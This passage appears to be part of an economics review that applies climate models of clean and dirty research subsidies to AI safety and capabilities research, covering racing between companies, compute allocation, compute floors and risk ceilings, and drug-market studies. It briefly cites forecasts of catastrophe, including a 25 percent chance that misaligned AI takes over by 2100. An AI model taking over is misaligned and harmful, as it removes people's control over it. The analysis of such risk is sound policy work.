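Having more companies makes the race worse in the main version of Gan's model. A fourth company raises capabilities research to 95 percent of computing power, the most the model allows. Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors (2026) reach a related conclusion, that when more companies share a fixed pool of industry resources, more of the pool goes to speed.

Gan describes his numbers as a scenario, and they aren't estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because Gan chose κ to make racing companies spend 50 percent of their computing power on capabilities research, the model isn't evidence that real companies race this hard. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. In the model, slowing down helps only because safety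 knowledge builds up over time. If it didn't, delay would just prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, so neither company gains by slowing down alone. This remains true even if safety progresses almost as fast as capabilities can. The paper suggests that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

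### Whether one region can act alone

The clean and dirty model gives a more hopeful result for competing countries. In a two-country version, Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy still requires global coordination, but that environmental regulation in the North alone may prevent a global disaster if the clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes.

Once researchers in the North have made the clean technology better than the dirty one, firms in the South can copy it. They have a commercial reason to do so even if they don't care about the environment and haven't signed an agreement.

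For one region's programme to work between AI powers, the other region would have to copy more than it invents. Consider the eight-year programme of research into safer designs from the earlier example, with one region paying for it and knowledge crossing borders freely. If the other region only copies, the programme still works. If the other region improves the less safe designs half as fast as the first improves the safer ones, the safer designs take about 16 years to catch up. If it improves them equally fast, the safer designs never catch up. The published model doesn't contain this two-region calculation. The United States and China both do a great deal of original AI research, so neither can count on the other mainly to copy.

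The region that acts would also have to let others copy its work. Solar panels are sold worldwide, but AI companies keep many of their methods secret and governments restrict exports of advanced chips. Publishing a safer design could spread it abroad but could also help a rival build more capable systems. Methods that improve safety without adding much capability would be easier to share.

Slow growth during the transition is another obstacle. A country might accept it for clean energy, since a few slower years wouldn't leave it vulnerable to its neighbours. It would be much less likely to accept slower growth for AI if it expected a rival to use the time to gain a military lead. The rival's companies could also win customers who still wanted the less safe systems, which would keep research on those systems profitable.

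Even if all these conditions held, the result would apply only to safer designs that can replace less safe ones. A foreign company would still have no commercial reason to copy safeguards that protect only outsiders.

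## Climate simulations of how large and how long a subsidy must be

The clean and dirty model shows that a temporary subsidy can be enough, but its size and length depend on the numbers economists use. For energy, they can start from data on fuel production, research spending and patents, but their answers still range from no subsidy to decades of heavy support. Most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions, some of which also matter for AI.

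### The original simulation

Acemoglu and colleagues end their 2012 paper with a simulation of the world's energy supply, divided into fossil and non-fossil energy. Every five years, scientists choose which sector to work in. If they all choose the same one, its technology improves by 2 percent a year. The starting technology levels are set to match world energy production between 2002 and 2006. Warming of 6°C counts as a disaster.

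The simulations use ε values of 3 and 10 and two discount rates, which measure how much less people care about well-being for each year it lies in the future. The rates are 0.1 percent a year, used by the economist Nicholas Stern, and 1.5 percent, used by William Nordhaus. Each cost in the table is the permanent cut in consumption that would be equally bad.

| ε | Discount rate | When the best policy moves research to clean energy | Cost of waiting 10, 20 or 30 years | Cost of using only a carbon tax |
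|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | At once | 8.5%, 13.4%, 16.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.5% | At once | 0.7%, 0.7%, 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | At once | 2.3%, 3.9%, 5.5% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 1.5% | Around year 50 | 0.04%, 0.1%, 0.2% | 3.2% |

At ε = 10, the carbon tax is very low and soon ends, and clean energy makes up 90 percent of production within 30 years. At ε = 3 and the lower discount rate, clean energy takes more than a century to reach that share, even though research switches just as early. In the last row, the carbon tax rises for more than 185 years. Temperatures rise for about 300 years and come close to the disaster level.

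Waiting ten years costs more than 200 times as much in the first row as in the last, and the difference comes entirely from two assumed numbers. Waiting costs almost nothing in the last row because the best policy would leave scientists in dirty research for about 50 years anyway.

The subsidy is smaller and ends sooner at ε = 10, because the same market shares then imply a smaller technology gap. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. According to Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2011), who wrote the critical comment mentioned earlier, the simulation starts with about 0.16 units of clean energy for each unit of dirty energy. This implies a gap of 2.5 at ε = 3 but only 1.3 at ε = 10. Clean technology would need about 46 years to catch up in the first case and 14 in the second. Without a carbon tax, the subsidy would start at about 2.3 times clean research profits at ε = 3 and 2.2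 times at ε = 10, as long as all the scientists moved together. (The gaps, times and subsidy rates come from solving the model's equations and do not appear in either paper.)

### An estimate from American energy companies

*Transition to Clean Technology* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016) fits a more detailed model to data on 1,576 American energy companies from 1975 to 2004. In the model, companies make each product with whichever technology, clean or dirty, is cheaper after taxes. Successful clean research usually improves clean technology by one small step, but about 4 percent of successes are breakthroughs that overtake the dirty technology at once.

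They measured the technology gap with patents. They classified companies as clean or dirty by the kinds of energy patents the companies held, counting nuclear power and energy conservation as clean. They then divided each company's patents among industries according to where its employees worked, and converted the totals into steps, each of which makes a technology 6.3 percent more productive.

The gap between dirty and clean technology therefore differs from product to product. Dirty technology is usually only a few steps ahead, but in 11 percent of products it leads by at least 20 steps, which makes it at least 3.4 times as productive. Clean technology leads in 9 percent. Because the gaps vary, the tipping point is less abrupt than in the 2012 model. As clean research continues, clean technology becomes competitive in more products, until clean research is profitable without a subsidy.

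Without any policy, clean research soon falls to almost nothing, and temperatures rise by another 11°C over 200 years. The best policy keeps warming below 2°C. It sets a very high subsidy for clean research, especially in the first few decades, and withdraws it as that research becomes profitable. The carbon tax starts very low, climbs to almost 90 percent after 130 years and returns to zero by about year 180.

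If the government had to keep the same rates forever, the best policy would be a 63 percent research subsidy and a 13 percent carbon tax. This would cost only 1 percent of consumption compared with the best policy that changes over time. A company that gets back $63 of every $100 it spends on clean research needs to earn $37 from that research to break even. The subsidy therefore has the same effect as adding about 1.7 times the company's profits, which is roughly the size of the subsidy in the 2012 model.

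The actual American subsidy for clean research was slightly too small to shift research away from dirty technology without a carbon tax. Federal money paid for 49 percent of research at clean companies and 11 percent at dirty ones, which Acemoglu and colleagues treat as a 43 percent subsidy for clean research. If the whole world kept this subsidy and had no carbon tax, research would stay dirty and the cost would be close to 100 percent of consumption. Adding a 23 percent carbon tax would make research switch quickly and reduce the cost to 1.2 percent.

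Relying on a carbon tax alone costs 1.9 percent of consumption, and the tax has to rise above 300 percent. Waiting 50 years costs 1.7 percent. The best policy after the delay is gentler than it would have been at the start, because the gap between clean and dirty technology has grown too large for a rapid switch to be worthwhile. The move to clean technology then takes about 300 years. If carbon did five times as much damage, the same delay would cost about 12.5 percent, and the best policy afterwards would be stronger.

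High early subsidies remain the best policy across a wide range of assumptions, including different discount rates and levels of carbon damage. How long the carbon tax should last is much less certain. If the government can change its rates only in a few steps, for example, the tax stays high for about 440 years. The model also leaves out sudden climate thresholds and assumes the rest of the world behaves like the United States. It matches several facts about how energy companies grow, but the tests don't check whether an earlier subsidy moved research from dirty to clean energy.

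### Is clean energy really a close substitute?

Hourcade and colleagues think the 2012 simulation makes the transition look much too easy. Coal and gas can't readily replace the petrol in a car engine, and much energy equipment lasts more than 50 years. An ε of 10 means that when fossil fuels become 1 percent more expensive relative to clean energy, their use relative to clean energy falls by about 10 percent. They point out that a response this large has never happened within five years.

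They also compare the model with studies of petrol use, which find that a 1 percent price increase reduces use by 0.3 to 0.6 percent. In the simulation, a 1 percent increase in the price of dirty energy reduces its use by 1.5 percent at ε = 3 and 2.4 percent at ε = 10. They conclude that ε must be below 1. When they run the model at ε = 0.5, controlling climate change requires stopping long-run growth.

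At that value, however, scientists would choose clean research without a subsidy. Hourcade and colleagues also notice this, and ask why most research has gone into dirty energy. They see the mismatch as a sign of a problem with the model, but it is also a reason to doubt such a low ε. Much of their evidence concerns the short and medium term, whereas over decades research changes what people can buy. Greaker and Heggedal, who criticise the 2012 paper on other grounds, consider a high value reasonable because clean technologies such as electric cars provide nearly the same services as dirty ones. The 2016 model doesn't settle how high ε is, because it assumes that the two technologies can make exactly the same products.

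Hourcade and colleagues reran the simulation and found that even at ε = 10, annual growth falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent in the first decade and stays slow for about 40 years. They think this would make the policy politically unacceptable.

They also object that the model fixes the number of scientists, so the government can move them but never train more. If the model let people choose between production and research, the best share of the population in research would be between 37 and 47 percent, depending on how productive research is. These shares are implausible, which suggests that the model is a poor guide to how much research a society should do. For AI, this is a reason to consider training new safety researchers as well as moving people out of capabilities research.

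Nowzohour (2021), in *Can adjustment costs in research derail the transition to green growth?*, partly defends the 2012 paper. That paper discusses at length how its conclusions change with ε, but its simulation uses values that the critics don't accept. The dispute is therefore mostly about which values of ε are realistic.

### Inventors who look ahead

In the 2012 simulation, scientists ignore any carbon tax that comes after their five-year patents end. Greaker and Heggedal introduced longer patents, which last until someone makes a better machine. With these patents, a future tax can remove the need for a subsidy today.

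Suppose a dirty invention would earn $100 in each of the next three five-year periods. A clean one would earn $60 in the first period and, thanks to a rising carbon tax, $200 in each of the other two. With a patent that lasts one period, a scientist chooses dirty research. With a patent that lasts all three, the clean invention is worth $348 and the dirty one $244, even if she values each later period 20 percent less than the one before. (These numbers are made up to show the mechanism.)

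Greaker and Heggedal find that at ε = 10, the best carbon tax moves all scientists to clean research without a subsidy. At ε = 3, clean technology starts much further behind, and the government also needs a temporary subsidy. The subsidy compensates clean inventors for the risk that a better machine will replace theirs. That risk is also one reason Greaker and colleagues later returned to giving clean research priority.

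The tax works without a subsidy only if inventors believe that future governments will keep it. A planned AI safety rule could similarly affect research before it takes effect, but only if companies expect the rule to last and expect to profit from their safety work once it applies. A company whose rivals can copy its methods within months has less reason to start that work early.

### Getting scientists to move

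The 2012 simulation uses the lower bound that Wiskich describes, which is enough only if scientists expect each other to move. A subsidy that moves scientists whatever they expect would start only slightly higher at ε = 3, at about 2.5 times clean profits instead of 2.3. At ε = 10, it would have to start at more than 7 times clean profits instead of 2.2. The gap is so wide because scientists in the simulation choose a sector only every five years, and the sector they choose improves by about 10 percent in that time. If they chose every year, the subsidy at ε = 10 would start at about 4.7 times clean profits instead of 3.7. (All these rates come from the same calculation as before, without a carbon tax.) The apparent size of the subsidy therefore depends partly on the model's time step, and a real government wouldn't know which number to use.

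Nowzohour adds a penalty for changing fields. Scientists who have just moved to clean research are less likely to succeed, and the penalty rises with the square of the share who move at once. If moving everyone at once lowered the newcomers' chance of success by 20 percent, moving half the scientists would lower it by only 5 percent. The penalty could come from skills that don't carry over or from the trouble new companies have raising money.

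Even a small cost of this kind can make the 2012 policy fail, because that policy makes clean research only just attractive enough for researchers to switch to it. If clean research becomes slightly less attractive, no researchers switch and the economy heads for disaster. With the 20 percent penalty, the starting subsidy at ε = 3 would have to rise from about 2.3 to 3.1 times clean profits to make all researchers switch at once.

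Nowzohour finds that the best policy under these costs starts more aggressively and spreads the move over about 15 years instead of 5. A slow response to a generous subsidy therefore doesn't prove that the subsidy has failed. Paying somewhat too much is also much safer than paying slightly too little.

Nowzohour also describes a version of the model by Mattauch, Creutzig and Edenhofer (2015), in which technologies improve through use rather than through scientists' research. The best policy in that version has to be permanent.

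### Markets that might switch by themselves

A subsidy may be unnecessary if dirty technology has limits of its own, such as the rising cost of extracting oil. Acemoglu and colleagues find that research is less likely to switch to clean technology by itself when private companies own the oil and can save it for later. The price of oil, minus the cost of extraction, then rises at the rate of interest, which may be too slow to offset progress in dirty technology. If fuel accounts for half of the share α and technology improves by 2 percent a year, their condition for guaranteeing a switch holds only if the discount rate is above 10 percent a year. Their simulation uses discount rates of 0.1 and 1.5 percent.

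The economist Derek Lemoine gives another reason, which doesn't require the fuel to run out. He treats machines and energy resources as complements, so better machines are worth less without more fuel to run them. In a simple example with an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed supply of fuel, doubling the quality of machines raises output by 33 percent the first time, 20 percent the second and 11 percent the third. Improving the leading technology becomes less rewarding, so researchers may turn to one that is behind, though it won't necessarily be clean.

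In AI, shortages of chips or electricity could make further capabilities research less rewarding in the same way. But this would favour safety research only if that research needed less of whatever was scarce.

### Which assumptions carry over to AI

At the 20 percent annual progress assumed in the earlier AI examples, a gap of 2.5 would close in 5 years instead of 46. Researchers might not learn a new field ten times as fast, so the time they need to switch could matter more for AI than for energy.

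The gap would also be harder to measure in AI, because the leading companies do both safety and capabilities research. In the 2016 data, 96 percent of observations have at least three quarters of their energy patents on one side, clean or dirty, so clean companies are fairly easy to tell from dirty ones.

Wasted subsidies could also do more harm in AI than in the climate model, because the money may go to work that is labelled as safety but improves capabilities. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that 10 percent of the research subsidy is wasted, and their results hardly change at 20 percent, but none of that waste improves dirty technology.

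The table brings these assumptions together. The last column applies them to AI and does not come from the climate papers.

| Assumption | Effect on the subsidy | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs are closer substitutes, with the same market shares | Shorter, because the technology gap must be smaller | Clear for safer designs that do the same job |
| Inputs are complements | Not needed to start clean research | Clear for safety that customers value as part of the product |
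| The government waits | Usually longer, because the gap grows | Clear if safer designs borrow little from capabilities research |
| Scientists wait for others to move | Larger at the start | Clear, since researchers and companies watch each other |
| Changing fields is costly | Larger at the start, with a slower switch | Clear for specialised researchers |
| Inventors profit for longer and expect a carbon tax | Not needed at ε = 10, temporary at ε = 3 | Partial, through expected safety rules or liability |
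| Technology improves through use | Policy has to be permanent | Partial, where developers learn from systems in use |
| Better machines need more fuel | Possibly not needed | Partial, because safety research may need the same chips |
| The dirty fuel becomes expensive | Possibly not needed | No clear counterpart |

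## Simulations in which AI systems do the research

The climate simulations all divide a fixed number of scientists between two fields. In AI, computing power (compute) is starting to substitute for scientists, because chips running a capable enough model can do part of a researcher's work. A company can add compute much faster than a country can train scientists, and can move it to a new field without waiting for anyone to learn the subject.

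### What changes when compute replaces scientists

The 2012 climate model wasn't designed for research done by AI systems. The points below are inferences from its assumptions, and the worked examples are calculated from its equations rather than taken from a published study.

The most obvious change is that research capacity grows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Suppose a company uses 50 units of compute for capabilities research and 5 for safety research, and is on track to double both in six months. It could instead give all 55 new units to safety research, which would then have 12 times as much compute, while capabilities research kept its 50 units. But capabilities research would progress more slowly than if it had received some of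 the new units, and a rival that used its own new compute for capabilities would pull ahead.

Research capacity can also grow without new chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better AI technology as getting more research out of each unit of compute and shrinking the share of research tasks that only humans can do, though that share never reaches zero. If safety research contains more of these tasks than capabilities research, a company that moves its compute to safety could have too few people to direct the work. The paper also mentions that experiments need compute of their own, which could hold back progress no matter how many AI researchers a company can run.

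Nowzohour adds a penalty for changing fields to the climate model. With AI systems doing the research, this penalty would probably be small because compute is easy to reassign. A shift toward safety would therefore be easy to start and to reverse. People who retrain as safety researchers might stay for years after a subsidy ends because of their skills and interests, but compute would go back to capabilities research as soon as that paid better. The tipping point would not change, since it depends on profits, but if the subsidy ended slightly too early, safety research would lose its whole workforce at once.

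Faster research also shortens every time span in the model. Closing a technology gap of 4 takes two doublings. If the field that has all the researchers improves by 2 percent a year, that takes 70 years. At 20 percent a year it takes about 8, and if the field doubles every six months, it takes one. The gap can widen just as quickly. At the fastest of these rates, it grows from 4 to 16 while a government spends a year passing a law. The subsidy then has to last two years instead of one and, at ε = 3, start at about 39 times the profits from safety research instead of 5 times.

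Finally, a few companies would decide how to use most of the compute. A company can move all its AI researchers together, so it avoids the problem of scientists who stay where they are because they expect everyone else to stay. It also expects to build the next generation of models itself, so it has more reason than the scientists in the 2012 model to care about what today's research leaves for later research to build on. But companies react to each other, and Gan's racing model suggests they would give up part of any safety gain to go faster.

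### If AI automates one kind of research first

The order in which AI automates the two kinds of research could matter as much as the overall speed. Cotton-Barratt's *AI safety tax dynamics* discusses this order, and the 2012 equations give a rough idea of its effect. In the earlier example, the safer designs start out a quarter as good as the less safe ones, ε is 3, and progress is 20 percent a year. Now suppose that AI makes one kind of research five times as productive.

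| What AI speeds up | Earnings from research on safer designs for each $100 from less safe ones, at the start | Years of subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, or both equally at the old pace | $15 | 8 |
| Research on safer designs | $74 | 1 |
| Research on less safe designs | $2.50 | 16 |

In the last row, unsubsidised research stays with the safer designs only once they are about four times as good as the less safe ones. In the middle row, it can stay with them when they are only about a third as good.

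The order has the opposite effect when customers value safety as part of the product. If AI speeds up capabilities research, safety becomes the bottleneck, and five sixths of all research eventually goes to safety. If AI speeds up safety research, safety's share falls to one sixth. Someone who funds protection for outsiders would need the same shares to keep safety level with capabilities, but would have to pay for all of the safety research.

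It isn't clear whether AI will speed up safety research or capabilities research more. Gan explains that a model that automates software engineering speeds up the research that produces its successors, because much of AI research is software engineering. He also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier.

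Safety research may also have to wait for capabilities research because some companies plan to use AI systems as alignment researchers. *Against racing to AGI* gives another reason, which is that results from weak systems may not hold for stronger ones, so researchers need strong systems to study. The paper presents this as an argument that supporters of racing could make, but it opposes racing.

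### Three uses of compute

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a working paper from November 2026, studies how one AI company should divide its compute among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. In the baseline, which Gan calls full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The paper covers the same period as his racing model, from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, and at full speed this period takes 18 months.

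If F is capability, which runs from 0 to 1, it advances at the rate

pace = R(F) × √(x × K)

Here K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capabilities research. R(F) is how productive a model of capability F is as a researcher, and it rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, a company that halves its capabilities research still advances at 71 percent of its earlier pace. This cut would delay the end of the period by 7.5 months if compute stayed constant, but delays it by only 4.1 months when compute grows.

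The hazard in each month is

hazard = [state risk + step risk × pace] × e^(−S)

State risk builds up every month a model is in use. Step risk, like the transition risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, comes from each advance in capability, and here it depends on the size of the advance, not its speed. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both risks in the same proportion.

A month of safety research at the baseline share removes about 8 percent of all later hazard. Half of what the company learns about safety comes from studying the models it already runs, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half comes from dedicated compute and has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

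### Should customers or capabilities research pay?

The company can take extra compute for safety from its customers or from capabilities research. If it takes the compute from customers, new capabilities still arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. Taking it from capabilities research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before capabilities reach each dangerous level, although the company also spends longer at that level. In the case Gan examines, moving a given share of compute to safety from capabilities research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than moving it from customers.

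This doesn't settle the question, because slower research also delays the end of the period, when finishing capabilities research frees the half of the company's compute that it was using. If customers can use that compute immediately, they lose a lot from each month of delay, so taking compute from them now is the smaller loss. If they can't, they lose little from delay, and capabilities research should give up some compute as well.

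In the baseline, customers are a cheaper source of compute than capabilities research only if they could use more than 63.5 percent of the company's compute after the period ends.

This threshold is sensitive to how quickly additional service loses value to customers, for which Gan assumes a square-root rule. If the value falls off faster, the threshold rises to 240 percent, and the compute for extra safety work should come from capabilities research no matter how much service customers can use. If it falls off more slowly, the threshold drops to 43 percent. The compute should also come from capabilities research in every case if that research starts with more than 64 percent of the total, because a small cut then causes less delay. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. He concludes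 that Anthropic should free up compute for extra safety work by slowing capabilities research, but the 73 percent includes compute for free users and for the company's own use of its models.

Gan then looks for the allocation that reduces risk the most without customers losing more than 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth.

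| Rule | Catastrophe probability if full speed carries a 75% risk | If full speed carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 25% |
| Safety gets a constant 14.8%, with the extra taken from customers | 58% | 16% |
| Safety gets more than a third at first and 5% by the end, with the extra taken from customers | 51% | 14% |
| As in the previous row, but capabilities research also gives up some compute, and customers can't use what it frees | 50% | 13% |

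The timing of safety research matters much more here than its source. In both columns, the best rule funded by customers cuts the cumulative hazard by nearly half, but the remaining risk is still very high if the first column is right.

These probabilities depend on the risks Gan assumes at the start. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and the 25 percent is one forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from another judgement in the same example, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Treating that regime as a 12-month pause at the start is his own interpretation. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says that he checked all the output himself. Those checks can show that the calculations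 follow from the assumptions, but nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

### Why safety work comes early

In the growth models of Jones and Aschenbrenner, safety's share of resources rises as people get richer. But in Gan's model, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls, by at least 10 percent a month in the baseline when neither share is at a limit. This is surprising because the company passes through the second half of the capability range in the last three months, and three quarters of the danger lies in that half.

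One reason is that the danger ends with the period. Knowledge gained at the start lowers the hazard for nearly the whole period, while knowledge gained in the final month lowers it only for the short time left. In Aschenbrenner's model, the danger can continue for centuries, so later safety work can still reduce much of it.

Another reason to act early is that the company's compute grows, but learning in the baseline depends on the share of compute that safety research gets, not the amount. Moving 10 percent of compute from customers to safety research takes 10 units out of 100 at the start and 57 out of 566 by month 15, but the 57 units add no more to learning each month than the 10 did. If learning instead rose with the square root of the total amount of compute, growth would make customer service and safety research more valuable at the same rate, and this reason for acting early would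 disappear.

The models also treat wealth differently. Gan's limit on lost service gives each unit of service the same weight throughout, whereas in the growth models extra consumption matters less as people get richer. Gan acknowledges that a falling value of extra service would favour later safety work.

Better AI researchers could also favour waiting, if safety research becomes more productive as models improve. Gan finds that its productivity would have to rise more than threefold over the period to reverse his result, and even that might not be enough. Capabilities research becomes ten times as productive over the same period for a given amount of compute. A similar rise for safety research would far exceed that threefold minimum, so the case for early work depends partly on safety research gaining less from automation than capabilities research.

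All of this is consistent with Cotton-Barratt's view that the required safety tax will probably peak once systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, because a company may need the most safety knowledge at that point and still do best to acquire it earlier.

### Compute floors and risk ceilings

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, discusses how the United States could control when companies develop AI above a given capability level. A commenter on the group's blog quotes the group as saying that the government could already require this, with little time to set it up.

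Gan lists four options from the proposal. Companies could pause work on capabilities and use all their compute for customers. They could do AI research only with models at least nine months old. A government could cap the existential risk each company creates, for example at 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. Or it could set compute floors, which are minimum shares of compute for particular uses. In the group's example, at least 70 percent goes to customers and 25 percent to published safety research.

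These floors would leave at most 5 percent for capabilities research, compared with 50 percent in Gan's baseline. According to his equation for the pace of progress, the 18-month period would then take about 33 months. Gan tests a milder version, in which capabilities research keeps 7.7 percent, so that the period takes 30 months. Putting that version into his equations gives a catastrophe probability of about 16 percent, far below the 51 percent that customer-funded safety achieves without any delay. If safety research turned out to be only half as productive as he assumes, the probability would be about 62 percent. (Neither the 33 months nor these probabilities for the milder version are figures from his papers.)

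Compute floors therefore make the pace of development predictable but leave the risk uncertain. A risk ceiling caps the risk, but companies may have to wait years before continuing development if safety research is unproductive.

Gan asks when a government can promise both to cap the combined hazard from three companies at about 0.05 a month and to let no capability arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, using the final model would alone create about 57 times the permitted hazard, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all compute goes to safety research, which makes about 17 months in total. The deadline leaves 30 months, so the government cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

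He also describes a policy that can satisfy both promises. For the first 12 months, the company uses all its compute for safety research. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can repeat the original development path with 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent and use the rest for safety. This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes. At that minimum, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. However, customers get no service until month 30.

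The policy relies on chips that arrive during the pause to make the postponed research easier. The clean and dirty model has no such effect, so when scientists leave dirty research for a year, that year of work is lost. But Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, and a company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for that growth.

The 12-month deadline stands for the time a foreign rival would need to catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't closely follow American companies. It predicts that limits on compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step in capability needs several times as much compute as the last, so giving up a large share of its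 compute sets a company back less than one might expect. If that is right, a delay of about a year may be tolerable, though these are rough estimates.

Amodei has suggested a much shorter delay. In November 2026 he outlined possible legislation that could include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In Gan's simulations, delaying development by a year requires companies to use research models that are 21 months old, so a wait of two or three months would probably slow development only slightly.

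### Must a compute floor be permanent?

In Gan's baseline, extra safety compute is temporary. The best rule funded by customers returns safety compute to the original 5 percent once the company is halfway to the final capability level, which at full speed happens in month 15. This follows largely from his assumption that the danger ends with the period, for example because the final AI system is still under human control and helps make its successors safe.

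The answer changes if the danger continues after the period ends. In one of Gan's tests, the final model remains as dangerous as it was at the end of the period, except insofar as further safety research reduces the danger. In that test, a constant safety share of 14.5 percent during the period results in a 99 percent probability of catastrophe.

His equations also show why some safety research would have to continue after the period. If safety kept its 5 percent of compute, the later hazard would total the equivalent of about 12 months at its initial rate. With no dedicated compute, it would total about 23 months, because the company would learn half as fast. If learning stopped altogether, the hazard would never fall and catastrophe would be certain. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) A government might therefore need a small permanent floor as well as a larger temporary one.

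Gan's model can't show whether a company would continue safety research after a floor ended, because the company in it follows the rule and has no aims of its own. The clean and dirty model suggests that this depends on what the research produces. A floor for safer designs could end once those designs had overtaken the less safe ones. A floor for protecting outsiders would have to last as long as the danger did, because customers wouldn't take over the funding. For safety that customers value as part of the product, a floor has an effect only if it is above the share a company would choose anyway, and only while it is in force.

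A floor could also depend on a condition instead of a date. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources from that research to serving customers, developing applications or making automated research safer. Because compute is easy to move, such a rule could take effect quickly. Inspectors would have to keep checking, though, because a company could move its compute back just as quickly when the condition no longer applied.

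Regulators would also have to distinguish between uses of compute. According to Gan, cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or serving customers, but safety research is harder to distinguish from capabilities research. Some safety research also speeds up capabilities. In Gan's tests, the probability of catastrophe can be about 6 percentage points higher when the regulator doesn't know whether this is happening than when it does.

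## Statistical studies of what redirects research

The models and simulations so far assume that researchers work on whatever pays best. Economists have tested this assumption in other industries, mainly medicine and energy. They look for events that changed the profit from one kind of research but not the science behind it, and then count clinical trials, new products or patents. Most of these studies find that research shifts toward whatever has become more profitable, but they differ widely on how much, and few track researchers after the money stops.

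Many of the results are elasticities, here meaning the percentage change in research when something else changes by 1 percent. If a market grows by 10 percent and companies respond with 5 percent more new drugs, the elasticity is 0.5. These elasticities are different from ε, the elasticity of substitution.

### Larger markets and new drugs

The effect of market size on innovation is hard to measure because a good new drug also creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, got around this by using changes in the age of the American population, which were unrelated to pharmaceutical research. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs that young people take shrank relative to the market for those that middle-aged people take.

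Acemoglu and Linn sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used a survey from the late 1990s to work out what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They then applied these fixed shares to the age groups' incomes from 1970 to 2000. The result is a "potential" market size, which changes only when the population or its income changes.

When a drug category's potential market grew by 1 percent, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4 percent. Actual spending also rose by about 4 percent, so the elasticity with respect to actual sales is about 1. A market with twice the sales would therefore attract about twice as many new drugs.

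Companies also seemed to plan ahead. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, and the number of approvals tracked the size of the market at the time of approval or five years after it. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that research responds to expected changes in the market 10 to 20 years in advance. Companies can foresee an ageing population much more easily than a change of government, so this doesn't show that they would trust a subsidy or tax promised that far ahead. The study also counts drugs without measuring how useful they are, and the extra drugs that a larger market attracts may be less effective than the rest.

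Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, find a much weaker response. They used sales in 14 countries from about 1997 to 2007 and counted new active ingredients launched anywhere in the world. To keep successful drugs from inflating the result, they used only the part of each market's size predicted by national income and deaths from the diseases treated. Their elasticity is 0.23, so doubling a market would bring only about 17 percent more new drugs.

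Even after the adjustment for actual sales, this is less than a quarter of the earlier estimate. Dubois and colleagues suggest several reasons for low elasticities. As a market grows, more companies enter it and competition cuts their profit margins. The easiest drugs to find may already be on sale, so each new one costs more to develop. Studies that use only American data may also find stronger responses because American margins are higher. These explanations are plausible, but the two studies differ in period, countries and method, so nobody can tell how much each difference matters.

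### Vaccines and basic research

Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policies that made certain vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government created a fund that protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits over side effects. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination in full.

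She compared the affected diseases with 26 others. Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 new clinical trials a year for each affected disease, and the policies added another 1.2 to 1.3. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted until the data end in 1999. Approvals of new vaccines also rose after seven years or more. However, trials for polio and for measles, mumps and rubella hardly increased, although those vaccines had the same protection from lawsuits as others whose trials did increase.

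The response looks much smaller in dollars. Finkelstein estimates that each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led companies to spend about 6 cents more a year on clinical trials. Dubois and colleagues estimate that one new drug requires $2.5 billion of additional revenue, and they cite development costs of $800 million to $1 billion. This roughly implies that companies spend 32 to 40 cents on research for each extra dollar of revenue. The estimate by Dubois and colleagues therefore implies a larger response in dollars despite its lower elasticity, although Finkelstein counts only clinical trials. Vaccine trials multiplied partly because there were few at the start. AI safety research also starts from a small base, so a modest sum could produce a large percentage increase without closing much of the gap.

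More research also didn't always improve health. Finkelstein concludes that for most of the affected diseases, the extra research was socially wasteful because companies were only taking sales from each other. But in one case, she estimates that better vaccines were worth more than the additional vaccinations the policy was meant to encourage.

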